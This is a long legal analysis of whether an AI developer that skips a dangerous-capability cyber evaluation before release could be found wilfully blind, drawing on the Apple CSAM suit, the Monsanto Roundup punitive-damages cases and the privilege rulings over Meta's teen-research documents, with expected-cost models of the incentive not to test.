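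West Virginia's case against Apple, filed in February 2026, is still pending. The state alleges that Apple "knowingly allowed" people to store and share child sexual abuse material and that its design choices "recklessly and foreseeably enabled" crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *West Virginia Sues Apple Over Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026). Apple had the case moved to a federal court, which sent it back. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials* reports that Apple has filed notice that it will appeal that decision. Neither court has decided whether Apple was wilfully blind, because one ruling was about immunity and the other was about which court should hear the case.

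West Virginia has evidence that Apple suspected abuse of iCloud. The state's complaint quotes Apple's head of fraud as saying in 2020 that iCloud was "the greatest platform for distributing child porn", according to JURIST's *West Virginia attorney general sues Apple over encryption, child pornography* (2026). Because this is an internal remark about one product, it is much stronger evidence than an executive's public warning about technology in general. But it doesn't identify any particular user or image, so a charge that required knowledge of a particular crime would face the same obstacle as the claim against Twitter.

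On avoidance, the Attorney General argues that Apple's failure to use the available detection technology "is not a passive oversight — it is a choice". The facts fit that description fairly well, since Apple announced a detection method and then abandoned it. The Washington Examiner's *Apple iCloud accused of failing to stop ‘child porn’* (2026) reports that the complaint also criticises Apple for expanding end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company storing a file from reading it. Adopting such encryption is a positive act, more like the detour that Posner imagined for Janis than a mere failure to ask. But it also protects customers from thieves and spies, so a company could have a good reason to adopt it without wishing to stay ignorant of crime.

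Federal law gives companies a reason not to search for child abuse images, because they must report those they know about and will find few if they don't look. West Virginia alleges that Apple made 267 reports in 2023, against 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. An AI developer that refuses on privacy grounds to monitor how customers use its model would also learn of few crimes. That might help it against a charge of complicity, which requires knowledge of the customer's plans. But customer privacy would not explain why the developer never found out what its own model could do. Section 230 may not protect the developer, because the model itself writes the attack code.

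### Applying the safeguards anyway

Larkfield's leaders may also have refused the test because they believed a clean result would give false comfort. A company that sincerely believes this has no reason to feel comfortable without a clean result either, so it should assume that the model might be dangerous and protect the public accordingly.

Precautionary treatment means applying the safeguards for a dangerous capability without first establishing that the model has it. For a cyberattack threshold, a developer might block requests to break into networks, check the identity of customers who want to do security research, and watch for misuse. A developer that does all this for an untested model gains nothing from not knowing whether the model has the capability.

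A company that refuses a test on principle may even lose money. In the earlier example, a perfect test was worth $9.3 million at a 69% chance of danger, because it might show that the $30 million safeguards were unnecessary. A company that refuses such a test when it is free, and pays for the safeguards, gives up that $9.3 million on average. A prosecutor would struggle to persuade a jury that it stayed ignorant for profit. Larkfield, by contrast, is keeping the old safeguards, which saves it the $30 million and leaves outsiders with the risk.

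In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These decisions are good precedents for acting on doubt, but both companies had tested their models first, so the decisions don't show that safeguards can replace a test.

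The practice has continued. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has a separate, higher threshold for novel weapons. A company that assumes without testing that its model has crossed the lower of two thresholds can still benefit from not knowing whether it has crossed the higher one. For example, safeguards that suit a model able to break into one company's network could be much too weak for a model able to attack a thousand at once.

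Developers also need to test their safeguards to know whether they work. This is usually safer than a full cyber evaluation, because testers can check that the model refuses forbidden requests without giving it a network to attack. A developer that objects to coaxing a model into hacking has no obvious reason to object to this test.

### Signs that the principle is sincere

Any company can think of a principle after the fact, so a jury would want to know when this one first appeared. A rule that Larkfield published before it had any reason to fear a result is more convincing than one a manager wrote the week after the near miss. It is harder to argue that a company invented an older rule to avoid one unwelcome answer, though age doesn't make a rule innocent, as the companies that told their engineers not to read patents found. Timing is a particular problem for Larkfield because it ran a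 cyber evaluation on its last model, so it must have adopted its principle since then. If its leaders changed their minds because of the attack on Hugging Face, there should be emails or minutes from the summer of 2026 in which they discussed it.

A sincere principle also applies when following it is against the company's interests. If Larkfield's leaders think it wrong to coax a model into attacking networks, they should also object to training it on hacking exercises or selling it to security firms as a tool for finding flaws. If they object only to the test that might delay the launch, the principle is probably a pretext. Apple is a mixed case. Its stance on privacy has brought it lawsuits and years of criticism, but privacy is also a hallmark of its brand, so the principle also earns it money.

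The most useful evidence may be what the company did after it refused. Someone who wants the answer but objects to the method will look for another method, as the researchers from MIT and Thorn did when the law stopped them from generating images. Larkfield could have disconnected its simulated network from the internet, tested the model on only the early stages of an attack, or asked AISI to run the evaluation. If its leaders tried these options and found that none would work, they have a strong answer to the charge that they avoided finding out, though releasing the model with the old safeguards may still have been reckless. If an engineer proposed disconnecting the network and they refused that too, the danger to outsiders no longer explains their refusal to test.

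## Tests avoided for fear of creating evidence

Suppose Larkfield had enough testers and no other objection to the cyber evaluation, but its managers cancelled it because a company lawyer warned that a bad result would put the company on notice of the danger, and that a victim could use this against it in court. Most people would find this worse than skipping the evaluation for lack of staff, but the lawyer's advice makes some sense, because the law generally punishes people for destroying evidence, not for declining to create it.

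In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined whether AI companies could be liable for what their models write, such as false accusations or help with crimes. They warned that where liability requires at least recklessness, companies might protect themselves "by not inquiring into what their model says or why". They also feared that the law would encourage developers to build systems that are opaque even to the developers themselves.

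Fixing a model can create evidence too. If a company retrains its model to stop it producing a certain kind of harmful text, the model becomes safer, but the retraining could help prove that the company knew about the harm, a record it would not create by leaving the model alone.

Henderson and colleagues thought that courts could reduce the problem by applying wilful blindness more broadly, or by treating a company's general knowledge that its models sometimes produce harmful text as sufficient. The second would be a large change. In copyright cases, for example, courts have required a website to know of specific infringements, though one appeals court let wilful blindness stand in for that knowledge. For defamation by AI, Henderson and colleagues preferred to drop the state-of-mind requirement and ask whether the developer had used standard practices to reduce the risk, which would leave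 developers with much less to gain from ignorance.

### How liability can discourage testing

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) analysed how legal rules affect whether people find out about a danger. Under strict liability, a company has the right incentive to learn about the risk, because it must pay for any harm that results from its ignorance. If it pays only for harm it knew about, it has a financial reason to stay ignorant.

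The earlier Larkfield figures, in millions of dollars, show how this works. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model causes an expected loss of 50, and better safeguards cost 30. If a perfect test costs 1 and Larkfield pays for the safeguards whenever the result is bad, testing costs it on average:

1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7

Releasing the model untested causes an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10. Testing would make society better off by 3, but whether Larkfield benefits depends on the law.

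| When Larkfield has to pay for the harm | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 7 | 10 | Test |
| Only if it actually knew of the danger | 7 | 0 | Don't test |
| If it actually knew, or if a court finds wilful blindness, with probability q | 7 | 10q | Test only if q is above 0.7 |

A 70% chance of being found wilfully blind is hard to reach. Someone must first trace the harm to Larkfield's model and bring a case. If that happens 80% of the time, the case must then succeed 87.5% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. Few prosecutors could promise that success rate when the disputed element is what a manager privately believed.

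Using 20% here is also a problem because a court that applied *Global-Tech* properly would not call it a high probability, so q should be close to zero and the doctrine gives Larkfield almost no reason to test. At the 69% that its head of safety reached, testing costs 1 + 0.69 × 30 = 21.7 and the expected loss from untested release is 34.5, so Larkfield saves money by testing if q is above about 0.63. The wilful blindness doctrine can therefore encourage a developer to test models it already strongly suspects, but it gives little reason to test models with a smaller risk, where a test might be just as worthwhile.

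A bad result could also cost Larkfield money in other lawsuits. Suppose people who say the last model hurt them could use a bad result on the new one as evidence, because the two models share much of their design. If this added 15 to the cost of a bad result, testing would cost 1 + 0.2 × (30 + 15) = 10. Larkfield would then gain nothing by testing, even if it were certain to be found wilfully blind for not testing. If the added cost were any higher, it would do better not to test.

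These figures leave out negligence, which victims could prove without showing what Larkfield knew. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest where negligence law gives victims little protection, for example when hackers take money without damaging property, or where the penalty for a knowing offence is much heavier than ordinary damages.

Making companies publish what they find can also discourage them from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) note that duties to disclose product risks, and liability for not disclosing them, reduce a firm's incentive to research those risks. A duty to publish test results therefore works better when companies must also run the tests, as in the EU.

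### Monsanto and the tests Dr Parry wanted

Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup contains glyphosate, which kills plants, and a surfactant, which helps the glyphosate get through their waxy surface. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen because of tumours in mice. In 1991 it said instead that there was evidence that glyphosate does not cause cancer in people.

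*Pilliod v. Monsanto Company* (2021), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes how Monsanto responded after four studies published in the late 1990s found that glyphosate and Roundup were genotoxic, meaning that they damage DNA, which can lead to cancer. Monsanto hired James Parry, a recognised expert on genotoxicity, to review the studies. He found evidence in them that glyphosate could damage DNA. One study had found Roundup more genotoxic than glyphosate alone, so he recommended testing whether Roundup's ingredients were more harmful in combination.

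Monsanto then sent Parry its own studies under a confidentiality agreement. He found deficiencies in them, listed unresolved questions, and recommended more tests. William Heydens, who was in charge of the company's product safety strategy, emailed two of its toxicologists: "We simply aren't going to do the studies Parry suggests." Heydens wanted somebody who was comfortable with Roundup's genetic safety and could influence regulators. Parry was not yet that person, and Heydens thought persuading him would take a lot of time and money. He added that the company was "currently very vulnerable in this area". Monsanto ran only some of the tests and did not give Parry's reports to the EPA.

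Monsanto left other studies undone too. After the mouse tumours, the EPA asked for a new mouse study and helped design one with more statistical power, but Monsanto never ran it. The company also admits that it never did a long-term animal cancer study on any of the glyphosate mixtures it sold in the United States. One of its toxicologists testified that such studies were unnecessary because scientists had tested glyphosate at higher concentrations than Roundup contains and the data on the other ingredients raised no concerns.

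### How the courts used the missing tests

Edwin Hardeman used Roundup from the 1980s until 2012 and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. A federal jury awarded him about $5.3 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $20 million, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that amount in *Hardeman v. Monsanto* (2021).

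Monsanto argued that it had not known glyphosate caused cancer and could not have known by 2012. It still had to pay compensation, because California's law on failure to warn covers dangers that were "known or knowable" from the best science of the time. The judges cited the mouse study, the published research and Parry's findings. A company gains much less from avoiding tests if it can be liable for what was knowable.

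To win punitive damages, Hardeman had to prove malice, which in California includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. The Ninth Circuit explained that conscious disregard requires actual knowledge of a risk and a failure to take steps that the company knows would reduce it. The judges relied partly on the missing tests and partly on internal emails. In one, a toxicologist wrote that he would react "with serious concern" if somebody wanted to test Roundup. Another toxicologist wrote that the company could not say Roundup was not a carcinogen because it had not done the necessary testing.

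This standard is easier to meet than one that requires knowledge of the harmful fact. The judges accepted that Monsanto knew Roundup *might* cause cancer, and thought this explained its reluctance to run Parry's tests. They also agreed with the trial judge that there was no evidence Monsanto knew Roundup *did* cause cancer, so an offence that required that knowledge would have needed more evidence. One judge dissented because he thought even $20 million was too much for a company that had ignored a possible danger while the science was still in dispute.

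Alva and Alberta Pilliod sprayed Roundup around their properties for about 30 years, and both developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A state jury awarded each of them $1 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to about $25 million for Alva and $45 million for Alberta. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced awards. It said the jury could infer from Monsanto's failure to run adequate studies that the company was dismissive of safety concerns. One of the three judges thought the awards were still too large but agreed that the evidence supported punitive damages.

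In its defense, Monsanto presented evidence that Parry later met company staff and agreed that glyphosate was not genotoxic and that some of his tests were unnecessary. If so, the company was right not to run those tests. But there was no written statement from Parry saying this, and jurors could weigh Heydens's email against Monsanto's account. Monsanto also said that it had acted in good faith and in line with regulators around the world. The court replied that good faith was a question for the jury, which had heard evidence against it.

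Even if Monsanto had never hired Parry, it would still have faced claims based on what was knowable, because the four studies that worried the company and the EPA's original classification were already public. A lawyer might conclude from these cases that hiring him was the mistake, since without him there would have been no reports to ignore and no email about ignoring them. But a plaintiff could then have asked why the company never consulted an expert.

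Punitive damages can also change the incentive not to test. The punitive damages that Hardeman kept were 3.8 times his compensation, so Monsanto owed 4.8 times his loss. If Larkfield had to pay 4.8 times the harm whenever a court found conscious disregard, and nothing otherwise, untested release at a 20% risk would cost it 48 multiplied by the chance of that finding. Testing would then save it money if the chance were above about 15%, compared with 70% without punitive damages.

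### Where the Roundup cases stand

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that Monsanto can't be liable under state law for leaving a cancer warning off Roundup's label (CBS News, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks*, 2026). The main issues were who decides what a pesticide label must say and whether federal law overrides state claims (Johnson, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*, 2026). The ruling conflicts with *Hardeman* and *Pilliod*, which had let such claims go ahead, so lawyers can no longer rely on those decisions for that point. Their discussion of Parry's tests is still a useful guide to what a refusal to test can prove, because that question is separate from who controls the label.

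The ruling also affects a $7.25 billion settlement proposed by Bayer, which now owns Monsanto. Insurance Journal's *Bayer’s $7.25B Roundup Settlement Gets Initial OK From Judge* (2026) reports that the deal aims to resolve most of the roughly 65,000 remaining claims and that a Missouri judge gave it preliminary approval in March. Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings* says the Supreme Court's decision clears the way for the settlement.

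Bloomberg Law's *Federal Judge Has ‘Grave Concerns’ About Missouri Roundup Deal* (2026) reports that Vince Chhabria, the judge at Hardeman's trial, doubted whether a Missouri court could bind people elsewhere who had used Roundup but not yet developed cancer. In June another federal judge sent the settlement back to the Missouri court after some cancer victims tried to move it, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Judge Sends $7.25B Roundup Settlement Back to Missouri Court* (2026). The Missouri judge was due to hold a hearing in July on whether to approve it.

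*Durnell* rests on federal pesticide law, so it gives an AI developer no direct protection.

### What fear of a bad result proves

Cancelling a scheduled test is good evidence of avoidance. The evidence is stronger if Larkfield's managers cancelled the test because an opponent could use the result against them, since their purpose was then to keep the company from having the information. This purpose would probably also satisfy a court that requires proof of motive.

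The managers might reply that they feared a written record of the result, not the result itself. Lawyers worry, with some reason, that juries will misread a rough early result or a blunt email. The toxicologist who wrote that Monsanto could not rule out cancer was describing the limits of the evidence accurately, and the judges still counted her email against the company. But managers who fear only the written record can ask the testers to tell them the result in person. They would then have actual knowledge, even without a written report. If they don't want to hear the result either, it is hard to believe that they feared only the record.

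Fear of a bad result is weaker evidence of suspicion. People seldom worry about a result they think is impossible, so the managers must have thought there was some chance that the model was dangerous, but that chance could have been small. If a bad result would lead to $200 million in lawsuits, a manager who thinks it is only 5% likely expects the test to cost the company $10 million, ten times the price of running it. She has a strong financial reason to cancel the test even though she doesn't believe that danger is highly probable.

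A jury can still give the cancellation some weight. Suppose the other evidence leads jurors to think there is a 30% chance that the release manager strongly suspected the model, and they then learn that she cancelled the test on legal grounds. If managers with a strong suspicion are three times as likely to do this as managers without one, the odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%. That might just be enough in a civil case, where the plaintiff usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, but it is far short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed in a criminal case.

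The cancellation is evidence about what the manager believed, but the suspicion element still requires the belief itself. If her notes from that week show that she sincerely put the danger at 5%, that element isn't met, however bad her reason for cancelling. Otherwise a court would be convicting her for wanting to be ignorant, which was Kennedy's objection to the jury instruction in *Jewell*. She may still be reckless if 5% was a substantial risk and she had no good reason to take it.

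Monsanto would probably have had the same defence to a charge that required it to know that Roundup causes cancer. Heydens's email is good evidence of deliberate avoidance, but a prosecutor would also have needed evidence that somebody at the company thought it highly probable that Roundup causes cancer.

Larkfield is in a worse position because its head of safety had put the probability at 69% before the lawyer said anything. If she made the decision not to test, the prosecutor can prove suspicion without the lawyer's warning and use the warning to prove avoidance, where it is the strongest. What she believed is the same even though the advice came from a lawyer.

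### When a lawyer is cautious about everything

Some lawyers would give the same advice about any product. Suppose that three years ago, when Larkfield's models could barely program, its lawyer had banned tests for dangerous abilities without the legal department's permission, and that the department always refuses. She has no view about whether any particular model can hack. Her advice is understandable, especially after internal research documents became evidence against Meta.

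The rule shows a general wish to avoid bad news, like a policy against reading other companies' patents, but it is almost no evidence of suspicion. In the earlier calculation, the jury learned something from the cancellation because managers with a strong suspicion were more likely to cancel. Under a rule that blocks every such test, managers cancel regardless of what they suspect, so the jury's estimate should stay at 30%.

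However, a blanket rule doesn't protect a manager who has her own reasons for suspicion. If Larkfield's head of safety read about the near miss, concluded that the new model very probably crossed the threshold, and was glad that the rule let her avoid confirming it, she had the necessary suspicion even though the lawyer did not. She could say that the rule prevented her from testing, which would be more convincing if she had asked for an exception and the legal department had refused. In that case, one person had the suspicion and another refused the exception, and whether a court can combine the two depends on the rules of attribution.

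Larkfield would also have to show that the rule was general in practice, which is hard because it tested its last model for hacking. A rule whose wording covers every dangerous ability does little to help the company if the legal department has refused only cyber tests.

A rule like this may be unlawful for other reasons. Larkfield could not follow it and still comply with the EU's duty to test, or keep a promise in its Californian framework to run a cyber evaluation. The lawyer's rule would avoid the evidence a test might produce, but the absence of a required test would itself be evidence against the company, and anybody could see it.

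### When there is more than one reason

Heydens's email shows mixed motives. He mentioned time and money, but he also wanted an expert who could influence regulators and worried that the company was vulnerable. He didn't mention lawsuits. A juror could read the email as a complaint about expensive studies, a fear of what they would find, or both.

The words "solely and entirely" in the *Jewell* jury instruction would have made mixed motives a strong defence, because any honest second reason would have defeated the charge. The Ninth Circuit's current instruction omits them. If avoiding knowledge had to be the only motive, a company could escape liability by finding one good excuse for not testing.

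We can settle the easier cases by asking whether Larkfield would have run the test if nobody could use the result in court. An easier case would be one where the managers kept the evaluation on the schedule despite a shortage of testers, then cancelled it an hour after reading the lawyer's warning.

The question is much less useful if either reason would have been enough. Suppose Larkfield would have cancelled for lack of testers even without the warning, and because of the warning even with plenty of testers. The result is the same without either reason, so by this method neither one caused the decision. Hardeman's case raised a similar problem about the cause of his cancer, because he had had hepatitis C, another known cause of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, for at least 25 years. The Ninth Circuit held that when two causes were at work and each was sufficient by itself, jurors should not ask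 whether the harm would have happened anyway.

That rule covers physical causes in Californian civil cases, and no court has to apply it to motives, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. If fear of the result was enough by itself to make Larkfield cancel, the managers were avoiding the truth, and a simultaneous shortage of testers doesn't make that avoidance less deliberate. Their lawyers would argue that the company would have been just as ignorant without the fear, so the avoidance changed nothing. This is a better argument for a lighter sentence than for an acquittal, because the avoidance element concerns what the managers did and why, not whether they could have learned the truth in other circumstances.

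A prosecutor still has to prove that the fear was strong enough. If the managers had already decided to skip the test for lack of staff when the lawyer's warning arrived, the warning can't have been a reason for that decision, but it could be a reason for a later one. If two testers returned from leave a week before the launch, ending the shortage, and the managers decided not to put the evaluation back on the schedule, the warning may have been the only reason left.

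## Proving what a company suspected and why it did not test

At Larkfield, the person who strongly suspected the model was dangerous may not be the person who cancelled the test. Suppose the head of safety thought there was a 69% chance the model was dangerous and told the company's lawyer, who advised against testing. The chief executive, who had heard only that the legal department opposed testing, then cancelled the evaluation and approved the release. Whether Larkfield was wilfully blind depends on the rules of attribution, which determine whose knowledge and decisions count as the company's.

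### Whose knowledge counts

American federal law has the widest of the main rules. Building on a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railroad's illegal rebates, courts hold a company guilty of a crime that any employee, even a quite junior one, commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the head of safety had cancelled the test herself and signed the release, Larkfield would be as guilty as she was, even if the board had never heard of the problem.

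If she suspected a problem but the chief executive, who did not share her suspicion, decided not to test, neither has committed the whole offence. Prosecutors would then turn to the First Circuit's 1987 decision in *United States v. Bank of New England*. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff just as they divide work.

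This approach could attribute to Larkfield a suspicion that none of its employees had. Suppose an engineer knows only about the last model's near miss and puts the chance of danger at 31%, while a sales manager knows only about the security firm's letter and puts it at 36%. By the earlier calculation, someone who knew both facts would put it at 69%. The company would then count as knowing enough to find the danger highly probable, even though everyone who works there thinks the model is probably safe.

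Critics of the decision object to adding up employees' knowledge in this way. Some read the decision narrowly, because the trial judge had also told jurors that a wilful breach required either an employee who wilfully failed to file or a bank that was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. Adding up knowledge was therefore not enough by itself. In 2010 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia threw out a False Claims Act verdict against the contractor SAIC, partly because the trial judge in that case had let jurors pool what employees knew. The appeals court thought this could make a company liable when no employee had the required knowledge. If Larkfield had certified an untested model to a federal agency, its lawyers would start with the SAIC decision.

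Pooling what different employees knew works even less well for proving wilful blindness than for proving knowledge. A court can add facts together, but the avoidance element depends on what a particular person was trying to avoid. A chief executive who cancels a test without suspecting anything isn't avoiding an answer, and attributing the head of safety's 69% estimate to him doesn't change why he cancelled it. A prosecutor would do better to show that some of her worry had reached him.

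English law traditionally attributed to a company only the state of mind of the people who ran it. In 1971 the House of Lords treated the manager of one Tesco shop as a different person from Tesco. A 2023 statute widened the rule for economic crimes, so that a company is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within her real or apparent authority. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this to offences generally. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, whatever her title, so Larkfield's head of safety might qualify as well as its chief executive. But one of them has to commit the whole offence, and on these facts neither does, so Larkfield would be better placed in a London trial than in a Boston one.

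Canada rewrote its rule after an explosion killed 26 miners at the Westray coal mine in 1992. For an offence that requires knowledge, a "senior officer" must be at fault, meaning someone who helps to set policy or manages an important part of the business. The company is guilty if that officer has the guilty state of mind and directs other people's work so that they do the prohibited act. Larkfield would therefore be liable if its chief executive privately suspected the model and told an unsuspecting release manager to ship it. The Canadian code also lets a court combine several employees' conduct, but only for crimes of negligence.

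Australia's federal code lets prosecutors establish a company's fault by showing that its culture, including unwritten practices, encouraged or tolerated the offence. If everyone at Larkfield understood that bad results were to be kept from the executives, this rule would fit better than the others, because prosecutors wouldn't have to find one executive who both suspected a problem and decided not to test. Prosecutors have seldom used the rule, though, and Australia's High Court treats wilful blindness as evidence that a person knew, not as a substitute for knowing.

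### Keeping bad news from the people who decide

A company can keep the person who approves a release from ever hearing that anyone is worried. If she arranges this herself because she has begun to suspect something, she is plainly choosing not to find out, just as if she had told the testers not to send her a result.

The case is harder to assess when someone else keeps the news from the chief executive. Suppose the lawyer, who already knows about the 69%, tells the safety team to leave it out of her briefing. In the United States, this may not help Larkfield much. The lawyer knew the figure and deliberately kept it from spreading, so one employee comes close to satisfying both elements, although a prosecutor would still have to connect that employee to the release itself. In England, where the rule considers only senior managers, the same step could protect the company completely unless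 the lawyer is senior enough to count as one. That gives senior managers a reason to stay uninformed.

Some filtering is unavoidable, because the head of a large company can't read every test report. The useful evidence is which results reach the chief executive. If routine passes do and results near the danger threshold don't, the filtering looks designed to keep the chief executive ignorant.

### Plans, budgets and messages

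Few managers write down that they would rather not know, so a prosecutor will usually have to build a case from routine records. A cancelled test plan is among the most useful, because it shows what the staff thought worth testing and when they changed their minds. If the reason given for the test is a near miss with the previous model, the plan is also evidence that at least the person who wrote it suspected a problem.

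Budget records can help show when money for a test was available. Suppose Larkfield had set aside $3 million for the cyber evaluation. If the finance department took the money back a month before the lawyer's warning, the shortage looks genuine. If the money was still unspent on launch day, the managers will need another explanation for not running the evaluation.

Rivals' practice is weaker evidence. If every comparable developer ran a cyber evaluation before release, Larkfield can hardly claim that such tests were impossible, but this doesn't show what its own managers believed. The rivals' tests could even help the managers if they had read that similar models passed.

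Records of who opened a file can help attribute knowledge to particular people. Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits* reports that a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over "collaborator" and "viewer" data for dozens of trial exhibits. Similar data from Larkfield might show that the chief executive opened the near-miss report the night before he cancelled the test. That would not prove he read it, but he could no longer claim that he never received it.

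Messages are usually the best evidence of why a company did something, but the important ones may involve a lawyer, and courts normally keep communications seeking or giving legal advice confidential. The crime-fraud exception removes that protection from communications that further a crime or fraud. Judges disagreed sharply about that exception when they considered what Meta's lawyers had told its researchers.

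### The four Meta documents

In October 2023 the District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer protection law over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta handed over documents and later took four back, claiming attorney-client privilege. All four were messages Meta researchers wrote to each other between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of related federal lawsuits.

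The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four communications. In the first two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove the parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms. The fourth was about a presentation for executives on the harmful content teenagers were seeing.

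Judge Yvonne Williams rejected two of the District's arguments. She decided that Meta had not lost the confidentiality of the messages through its poor record-keeping or through an executive's public denial in 2021 that the company buries research it dislikes. But on 23 October 2025 she applied the crime-fraud exception. She needed only probable cause, and she read the exception to include other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" research to reduce Meta's liability in a case that had already begun, and she thought this obscured what that case was meant to decide. She said she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit any wrong.

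Meta disagreed. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), a spokesperson called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026) reports that she said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages.

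On 12 January, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handled disputes over evidence in the federal lawsuits, reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes his reasoning at length. Kang agreed that advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence could lose its protection, but he found no such advice in these documents. The first two discussed rewording a study proposal, but nobody reworded it. The third showed, at most, discussion with lawyers about redesigning the study. Staff edited the slides in the fourth, but the earlier versions survived.

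Kang therefore let Meta keep the lawyers' advice confidential but ordered it to hand over the earlier versions, so that the plaintiffs could compare the texts for themselves. He said his ruling would lose a basic premise if those versions did not exist. He also noted that he and Williams were applying different law. In May he again refused to pierce Meta's privilege claim over the slides and ordered Meta to produce the original version, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

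Meta asked the District's appeals court to overturn Williams's orders before trial, and the court declined on 16 July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. That test is very hard to meet, so the refusal doesn't mean that the appeals judges would have decided as Williams did.

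### Whether ordinary legal advice was at stake

Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, supported Meta in that appeal. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), they argued that nearly all advice about legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove, so if "obfuscating" liability is misconduct, the exception to confidentiality would cover nearly all such advice. Lawyers routinely tell staff not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion and not to write "this is negligence" in their notes. A company that feared losing confidentiality might stop asking for advice and censor itself.

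The groups also attacked a second reason Williams gave in January, that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud. Evidence of a fraud is different from advice that helps to commit one, and the groups complained that Williams had not linked the messages to any false statement to the public. They argued that her reasoning would let anyone who alleged fraud obtain the defendant's legal advice. Finally, they objected that she had refused to consider sworn statements from Meta's employees, which Kang had taken into account.

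The complaint about evidence is persuasive, since a judge who suspects that lawyers helped to hide something should hear their explanation. The comparison with routine drafting advice is less persuasive, because telling a researcher to label a guess as a guess makes a document more accurate, while telling her to remove a finding because investigators could use it makes the document less informative without making it more accurate. Still, that advice did not necessarily further a crime or fraud, particularly if the finding survives in an earlier draft.

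The case for applying the exception to Larkfield would be strongest if skipping the test were part of a fraud. Suppose the company wants to certify to a federal agency that its model can't break into networks, and its lawyer advises skipping the evaluation so that nobody can contradict the certificate. Her advice helps the company make the false claim. If she only says that a bad result would help people suing over the last model, it is much harder to identify a crime or fraud that she is furthering.

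Whether the exception applies also depends on when the advice was given. Plaintiffs suing Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI over their training data have tried to use the exception, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta again averts loss of attorney-client privilege on Kadrey’s asserted crime-fraud* (2025). In the Meta case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in its *Discovery Order* to apply it to a document that Meta had created after the alleged crime was complete, since the document could not have furthered the crime. By that reasoning, the exception could cover a warning that Larkfield's lawyer gave before the release, but not a memo she wrote afterwards about how to defend the decision, unless the company was still selling the model.

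### Advice about research that has not happened

On 15 January 2026, the California state court in Los Angeles that was handling similar lawsuits issued the ruling that comes closest to addressing a company's decision not to test. As the Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote the ruling, legal advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities", how to describe research and whether to publish it is confidential. The advice stays protected unless someone destroys evidence about the research or conceals it in litigation.

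If Larkfield's lawyer advises against running the cyber evaluation, her advice concerns future research, and there are no results to destroy. A Los Angeles court would probably keep the advice confidential even if her only aim was to avoid creating evidence. Kang's solution would not help the plaintiff much either. He could order Meta to produce the text from before the lawyers' advice, but Larkfield never obtained a result, so it has no earlier version to produce. It may have an earlier version of the test plan, and if someone deletes that, the company loses the protection that the Los Angeles ruling offers.

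Under the ruling, a plaintiff may still comment on the research itself, its direction and a company's failure to publish it, but not on the confidential advice that may have led to those decisions. At Larkfield, jurors could learn that the last model nearly reached the threshold, that the staff had scheduled a test of the new one, and that the managers cancelled it. Courts don't usually treat the date of a meeting with a lawyer as confidential, so jurors might also hear that the cancellation came an hour after such a meeting.

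But jurors would not hear the warning. In the earlier example, jurors who learned that the release manager had cancelled the test on legal grounds went from 30% to 56% confident that she strongly suspected the model. If they learn only that she cancelled it, their confidence rises only to 39%, assuming that managers with a strong suspicion are one and a half times as likely as other managers to cancel a test. In a circuit that requires proof of motive, the case could fail without the warning.

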